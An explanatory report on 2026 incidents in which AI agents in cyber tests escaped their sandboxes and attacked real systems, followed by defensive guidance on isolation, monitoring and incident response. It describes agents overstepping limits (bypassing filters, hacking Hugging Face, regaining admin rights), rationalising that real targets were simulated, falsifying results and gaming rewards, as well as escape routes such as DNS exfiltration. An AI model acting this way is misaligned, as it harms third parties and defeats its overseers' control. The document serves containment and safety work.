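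OpenAI had another escape two months later, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

### Agents with permission to go online

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (about 8 per cent). Anthropic's September report mentions that the institute had reported an incident while testing Mythos 5.

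These agents were meant to be online, so a hole in the network's isolation cannot explain their actions. The actions are therefore better evidence of how agents behave than cases in which an agent was wrongly told it had no connection. However, an agent may exceed its permission because its instructions did not make the limits clear.

### Faulty tests or reckless agents

One explanation for the incidents is faulty test infrastructure. In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure to align the models with human intentions. In those exercises, its agents were instructed to attack something and told that they had no open connection, but there was one, and they used it. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

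The other explanation is that the agents carried on after signs that a target was real or out of scope. Anthropic moved towards this view in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now describes the models' behaviour as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards whatever justified continuing.

The best evidence comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that uploading the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said that the evidence came from real systems in response to only about 1 per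 cent of it.

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model settled on its plan, and let the model continue from there. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of the repeats, compared with about 11 per cent without that evidence. But it went ahead with actions outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. When a message explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 per cent of the repeats, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

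A reminder of the limits worked well only when it was recent. When the last message told Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of the repeats. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40 per cent, and without the reminder it never stopped. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm, but the model could still continue what it was already doing despite them. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could be many turns old by the time it mattered. The experiment did not test such an instruction.

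Opus 4.7's behaviour supports both explanations. It identified the company as real and attacked anyway, barely checking whether it was allowed to. But nobody had told it which systems were off limits, and it continued much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

The internal research model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. This looked like evidence that newer models behave better, and the July report cited it as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, which suggests that it may have stopped by chance the first time.

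The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents ignoring limits. The agents had a rule about how to solve the task, discussed it at length and worked to get around it. OpenAI's infrastructure also contributed, because thousands of agents shared a vulnerable server and many had impossible tasks. Some earlier runs had left traces that later agents could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code on the package server and used them to regain administrator rights.

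Faulty training tasks can also make agents more reckless. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website had no function for this. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The faulty task and the automatic check that rewarded the result may therefore have trained the model to look for ways around its restrictions.

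OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare, but the company's timeline shows agents trying to get online and exchanging messages in ordinary training runs from May. The first of these agents was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not reach. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes more than break-ins, but it makes the agents' conduct look less exceptional.

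The evidence across these cases suggests that both the infrastructure and the agents were at fault. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not have changed how the models treated evidence that they were doing harm. The agents' behaviour matters most in the Hugging Face attack and the UK tests, which a mistaken belief that the internet was simulated does not explain.

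### What the records leave open

Researchers cannot tell for certain from the records what an agent believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the answers as private notes, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that interpret a model's internal signals, but found only weak evidence that the model's written claims differed from its internal state.

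OpenAI set the dates covered by the outside investigation of its agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

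The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

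OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators with editorial independence and as much access as the US agency that investigates transport accidents has.

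It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Others continued until Hugging Face cut them off the next day, but activity had already fallen sharply.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive says he sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The article says the incident will likely raise questions about liability and disclosure, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement.

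### Why these counts are not failure rates

Very different rates can be calculated from these incidents:

| Count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs in Anthropic's first three incidents, among the runs it first reviewed | 6 of 141,006, or 1 in 23,500 |
| Runs in all four incidents, among the transcripts in the wider search | 7 of about 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |
| UK runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122, or 8 per cent |
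| Repeats in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, in a simulation based on its incident | About 80 per cent |

The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they cover nearly the same incidents. Most of the runs in the wider search gave the agent no reason to attack anything. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had an open connection and could not reach its intended target, but Anthropic has not published that rate. The simulation recreates this situation, which is one reason its rate is so high. In it, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time.

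None of these figures measures how often an ordinary product fails. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were told to carry out attacks, ran for a long time and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Some were unreleased models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its agents with the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex, could reduce their tendency to break into out-of-scope systems by more than 99 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

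Both companies tested their own safeguards, and nobody has independently confirmed the results. Even a rate 100 times lower would produce the same number of incidents if people used the product 100 times as often.

### Halted tests and paused training

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July and initially blocked all outgoing connections from the research containers. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models, although it found another copy six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. OpenAI reported in August that ExploitGym was still disabled and that other work could resume only case by case.

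Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since set security requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards. Its own tests now include an exercise with a deliberately faulty setup and no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

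After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they use tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. In July, it had restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after taking the compromised package server offline, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

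## Isolating the environment and testing the isolation

Developers should begin by listing what the agent could harm. For the eight-machine network, the list includes the developers' other computers, the outside services that the range uses and, if the firewall fails, anyone with an internet connection. An agent can also do harm without hacking. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that nobody noticed for 72 days. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, also mentions unauthorised payments and control of physical machinery.

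For each item, the developers write down how the agent could reach it, which barrier blocks that route, and what would alert them if the barrier failed. If an item has no barrier or no alarm, they need to add the missing piece before the first run.

### The compute boundary

The next decision is whether to run the agent's commands in a container, in a virtual machine or on a separate computer. Containers share the host's kernel, and even a virtual machine relies on the host's software for its disk and network connection. A separate computer does neither, but it is isolated only if it stays off the office network.

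Tests in 2026 showed that containers (Help Net Security, *Breaking out*) and ordinary virtual machines (Dinaburg, 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*) are not enough on their own to hold the most capable agents. A virtual machine is still ample for a reinforcement-learning defender that can only pick from a fixed list of actions. For a leading language model instructed to attack, developers should run the virtual machines on a computer that does no other work and stores no valuable credentials.

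Several layers of isolation are safer than one if no single flaw can break them all. When researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents could escape from containers, they ran the containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that got out of its container was still in a closed environment.

The language model usually runs on other servers, so the sandbox needs a link to them. A relay program can open this link from the outside, send each command in and read the output, so the sandbox never has to open a connection. The relay should treat everything it reads as potentially hostile. According to the National Law Review, the US agencies give similar advice about monitoring programs, because a model's output may contain an attack on the program that reads it.

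### Egress and permitted services

The firewall should block all outbound traffic by default and run on a machine that the agent cannot log in to. It needs rules for both IPv4 and IPv6, because blocking one does not block the other. The developers then permit individual connections. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with all traffic to them passing through a monitored gateway. Permitting a whole website can be too broad. An agent that can download a library from a code-hosting site may also be able to upload files there, which would let it publish an attack or leave messages for other agents.

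Every service that an agent may use is part of the boundary that isolates the agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, but they took over a package server that did. Developers can check a service by assuming that the agent fully controls it and listing what the agent could then reach. For a package server, the list should contain nothing outside the range. Developers can meet this requirement by downloading and checking packages on a separate machine, then copying them to a server with no internet connection. Each run gets its own read-only copy of the server, because agents can use a shared server to exchange messages.

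Name resolution, which turns a website's name into a network address, is an easily overlooked way for data to leave the range. When a name server has no record of a name, it normally queries other servers on the internet. An agent can hide information in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the server for that name will receive it. A name can have about 250 characters, so a thousand look-ups could carry up to 250 kilobytes, enough for a long list of stolen passwords. The range's name server should therefore answer from a fixed list and never forward a query.

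Credentials should work for one run and one purpose. If a run lasts two hours, its password for the package server can expire after three. If the password lasted a year, any later agent that found it in that time could use it. Developers also need a quick way to cancel credentials during a run. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

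Machines should also be single-use, including the ones that support the range. Resetting only the targets would leave in place anything agents had hidden on the package server, such as the key material that OpenAI's agents used to regain control of their package server.

The agent's instructions should name the systems it may attack and state that everything else is real and off limits. They should not say that there is no internet connection, because the agent may use that to dismiss signs that a target is real. Reminders soon lost their effect on Mythos 5, so the software that runs the agent could repeat the limits whenever a command involves a new address.

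### Keeping the targets fictional

Fictional targets limit the damage if the isolation fails, because attacking something that exists only in the range harms nobody outside it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards in numbered documents called RFCs, has reserved names and addresses that are useful for creating such targets.

RFC 2606 (1999) reserves names that end in .test, .example, .invalid or .localhost, so no company can register one. Under RFC 6761 (2013), a name server should by default answer that a .test name doesn't exist, without querying the public servers, but developers can configure the range's own server to give an address. RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, which is less suitable as a target because it is a working website.

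A .test name would have avoided the clashes in which a fictional company shared its name with a real domain, but an agent can tell from such a name that it is in a test. For a more realistic name, developers can register an ordinary domain and use it only for the exercise. If an agent escapes and looks for the target online, it will reach the developers' server, which can raise an alarm. The developers have to renew the domain for as long as anyone uses the exercise, or another organisation could take it over.

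RFC 5737 (2010) reserves three blocks of 256 IP addresses for examples in documentation, beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. Nobody should be using them on the public internet, and network operators are supposed to discard traffic to them. These 768 addresses are plenty for the Swedish range's 37 machines but too few for a simulated internet with thousands of sites.

Many ranges instead use private addresses, such as those that begin with 10. These don't work on the public internet either, but the developers' office network may use the same ones. An agent that got past the firewall could then mistake an office computer for part of the exercise and attack it.

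Reserved names and addresses are only conventions, so a range that uses them still needs a firewall. They also don't cover everything an agent might look for, such as the package name that led Mythos 5 to PyPI. Before the first run, developers should search the exercise documents for package names, email addresses and account names, and make sure each leads to something inside the range.

DARPA went further in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016 by using an operating system made for the contest, called DECREE. The competing systems attacked and repaired programs that were also written for the contest. A program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, such as sending data or reserving memory, compared with several hundred on Linux. The program files also had their own format, so neither the programs nor the attacks on them would run on an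 ordinary computer.

A system built for DECREE needs adapting before it can work on ordinary software. DECREE is also a poor test of language models, because much of their skill comes from knowing real software. A compromise is to write a new application with a common type of flaw and run it on Linux. The agent can then use what it knows about Linux, but its attack on the application will not work on anyone else's systems. A ready-made container from Vulhub takes less effort, but a successful run produces an attack that may work on every unpatched copy of the same software.

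### Supplying outside resources

A useful agent often needs things from the internet. Dinaburg lists downloading and building software, doing research and setting up services among the tasks for which people want an agent's full capabilities. Developers can provide these resources in four ways:

| Method | What the agent can use | What it lacks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mirror | Packages and manuals copied in advance | Anything the developers did not copy | The agent takes over the mirror |
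| Recorded web pages | Saved answers to particular requests | New searches, logins and forms | The pages contain the solution |
| Simulated internet | Working websites, mail and name servers | The variety of the real internet | Real names and addresses lead to real owners if isolation fails |
| Monitored live access | Almost everything | Repeatable results, because websites change | The agent harms someone before anyone stops it |

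A local mirror is the best starting point. After trial runs, developers can check the failed requests and add the packages that a real user would reasonably need. If the task requires reading, they can add recorded pages with published solutions removed.

A simulated internet takes more work, but it is the only isolated option in which the agent can register an account, send an email or attack a third party and get a response. TopGen, an open-source tool from Carnegie Mellon University, can imitate many websites, name servers and mail servers on one machine. Developers often give the simulated sites the names and addresses of real ones to make them convincing. This is harmless while the range is closed, but an agent that escapes could continue its attack against the real sites.

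Live internet access is hard to make safe, even when it is monitored. A gateway can block uploads, but even a request to read a page can carry an attack on the website. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs with permitted internet access. Live access is easier to justify when a person approves each new destination, although this slows long runs.

### Whether isolation hides an agent's abilities

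Strict isolation can make an agent look less capable than it is. A real attacker can read about a newly published flaw, download a specialised tool or ask another AI model for help. If a company tests its model without these resources and trusts the score, it might release the model with too few safeguards.

It is hard to measure how much internet access helps because it also makes cheating easier, as it did in Lee and colleagues' web-search experiment.

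A fairer comparison would give the agent the same tasks with no outside resources, with a mirror, and with a mirror plus recorded pages that contain no solutions. Suppose it solves 40, 55 and 56 per cent of 200 tasks. The mirror then adds 30 solved tasks, while the pages add only two, which could easily be chance. Live access would probably add little on those tasks.

Developers can't test some abilities in isolation, such as persuading a company's staff to open an attachment or finding a server that everyone has forgotten. They can test these in a supervised trial with the owner's permission, as in the ARTEMIS trial at a university. The claim that isolation hides capabilities therefore supports equipping the sandbox well, but gives little reason to let an attacking agent use the internet unsupervised.

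Isolated tests can also show whether an agent exceeds its task when it has the chance, without putting outside organisations at risk. On the eight-machine network, developers could add a ninth machine that belongs to a fictional supplier, tell the agent to leave it alone, and count the runs in which the agent breaks in. That machine needs a flaw that the agent can easily exploit. Otherwise, a low count may only mean that the agent tried and failed.

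A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, although stronger evidence of a real connection had little effect on how often Mythos 5 went ahead.

### Testing the barriers

Before each run, a script should try to connect to the outside from every machine, including the package server, the name server and the monitoring machines. It should try both as an ordinary user and as an administrator, because the agent may gain administrator rights. The target should be a server the developers own, so that the test doesn't disturb anyone else. At 1,000 attempts a second, trying all 65,535 TCP ports takes just over a minute per machine. The script should also look up a name on the developers' own domain and check whether the query reaches the domain's public name server.

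A broken script might report that every connection is blocked. To rule this out, the developers occasionally open a connection on purpose and confirm that the script finds it.

A check of this kind would probably have found the open connection in Anthropic's exercises before any agent used it. It could have missed the weakness in OpenAI's package server, because the agents had to exploit a flaw there to get out. Finding such weaknesses requires attacking the boundary, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems do this before the controls go into use. They would allow AI systems to take part only if actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Developers therefore need a second barrier around the one they are testing, like the virtual machines in the Oxford experiment.

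Planted markers, or canaries, can reveal an escape that the other checks missed. A canary can be a password that opens nothing but sets off an alarm when used. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies suggest using canaries to detect agents with access beyond their limits. The markers must be reachable only by leaving the agent's permitted area, or normal exploration will set them off. The developers should also trigger each one themselves to check the alarm.

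All these tests need repeating after every change to the environment, even a software update, and for a new model, which may find a flaw that the previous one missed. The agencies recommend replaying the agent's recorded actions after an incident to check that the stronger controls would have caught them. A replay tests only the route that the agent used, and OpenAI's agents soon found another route in July.

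A stop drill measures how quickly the developers can halt everything. They start harmless programs in place of agents, and each program sends a signal every second. They then raise a false alarm without warning the staff on duty and time how long the signals continue. If 1,200 agents each issue a command every ten seconds and the staff take ten minutes to react, the agents can issue another 72,000 commands in that time, so the first response should be automatic. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop were similarly concerned that agent failures may happen faster than people can respond.

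The drill should also include a monitoring failure, because the agents should stop when nobody can see what they are doing. Afterwards, the developers check that the old credentials no longer work and that no copy of the model is still running, as one was at OpenAI.

The developers also store a record of the configuration with each run, including the firewall rules, machine images, software versions, permitted services and connection test results. If they later discover that one configuration had an open connection, they can find the runs that used it without having to search every transcript the way Anthropic did.

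### How many clean runs are enough

Developers may want to show that escapes are extremely rare. If the true rate is $p$ per run, the chance of seeing no escape in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $p$, they need enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without an escape. If each run takes 20 minutes, 100 copies of the environment running in parallel would need about 42 days. If there were a single escape, the test would need about 474,000 runs in total.

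The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs with the same configuration share the same faults. If someone leaves a firewall rule out of a configuration, the connection is open in every run that uses it. Suppose the 300,000 runs used 30 configurations, with 10,000 runs each. Even if none of the 30 had an open connection, up to 9.5 per cent of all configurations made in the same way could have one.

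A common approximation for the effective number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per configuration and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of runs that share one. With $m = 10{,}000$ and a correlation of only 0.01, the 300,000 runs are worth about 2,970. They would then support a limit of roughly 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times weaker than the developers wanted.

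A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed an escape, and Anthropic's first review missed one of its four incidents. If reviewers catch half of all escapes, developers need twice as many runs for the same level of assurance.

A connection test finds an open port in minutes, whether or not an agent would have used it, so running large numbers of agents is an inefficient way to look for configuration faults. Agent runs are more useful for finding unknown flaws, and developers learn more from these runs by varying the configuration.

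### The US government's ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST published its guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. MeriTalk explains that "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

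| Stage | Practice | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit access and communication to what the task needs; expect agents to find misconfigurations |
| | 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Define levels of severity; run drills; let outsiders report incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watch the model, the software that runs it, the host and the network |
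| | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and their logs; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, logs and rejected actions; have people verify the key facts |
| | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; cancel credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Rebuild from verified copies; test every barrier; record the remaining risk |
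| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not the final target |
| | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties; share near-misses voluntarily |
| | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The document defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An open connection that no agent used could therefore count as a near-miss. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they fall outside the definition.

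According to the National Law Review, Practice 7 advises that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour involved nor make it harder to detect in future. Penalising every detected escape could make escapes harder to detect, because training would favour agents that escape unnoticed. Developers could instead leave the affected trajectories out of training and repair the environment.

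In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the document mainly for neglecting the victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the organisations he lists was training or testing an agent when it was affected, so the guidance was not written for them. He also points out that the monitoring advice omits identity systems, which record the accounts and access tokens an agent uses.

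The charge is too strong if it means that the agencies forgot about third parties. They ask developers to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents (practice 2), and to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts (practice 8). But these practices are voluntary and written for developers, so a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems gets little guidance.

Late notification makes this gap more serious. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the Australian logs would have been deleted six days after the notification, and the three companies' logs could already have been gone. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on AI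 misuse and malfunction, which could include advice for victims.

Developers can already make their agents easier to trace by sending all permitted traffic from IP addresses registered in their own name, with a contact for reports. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know whose agents were responsible. If agents attacked through someone else's computer, as OpenAI's partly did, a registered address would not identify the developer to the victim, but the owner of that computer could find out whom to contact.
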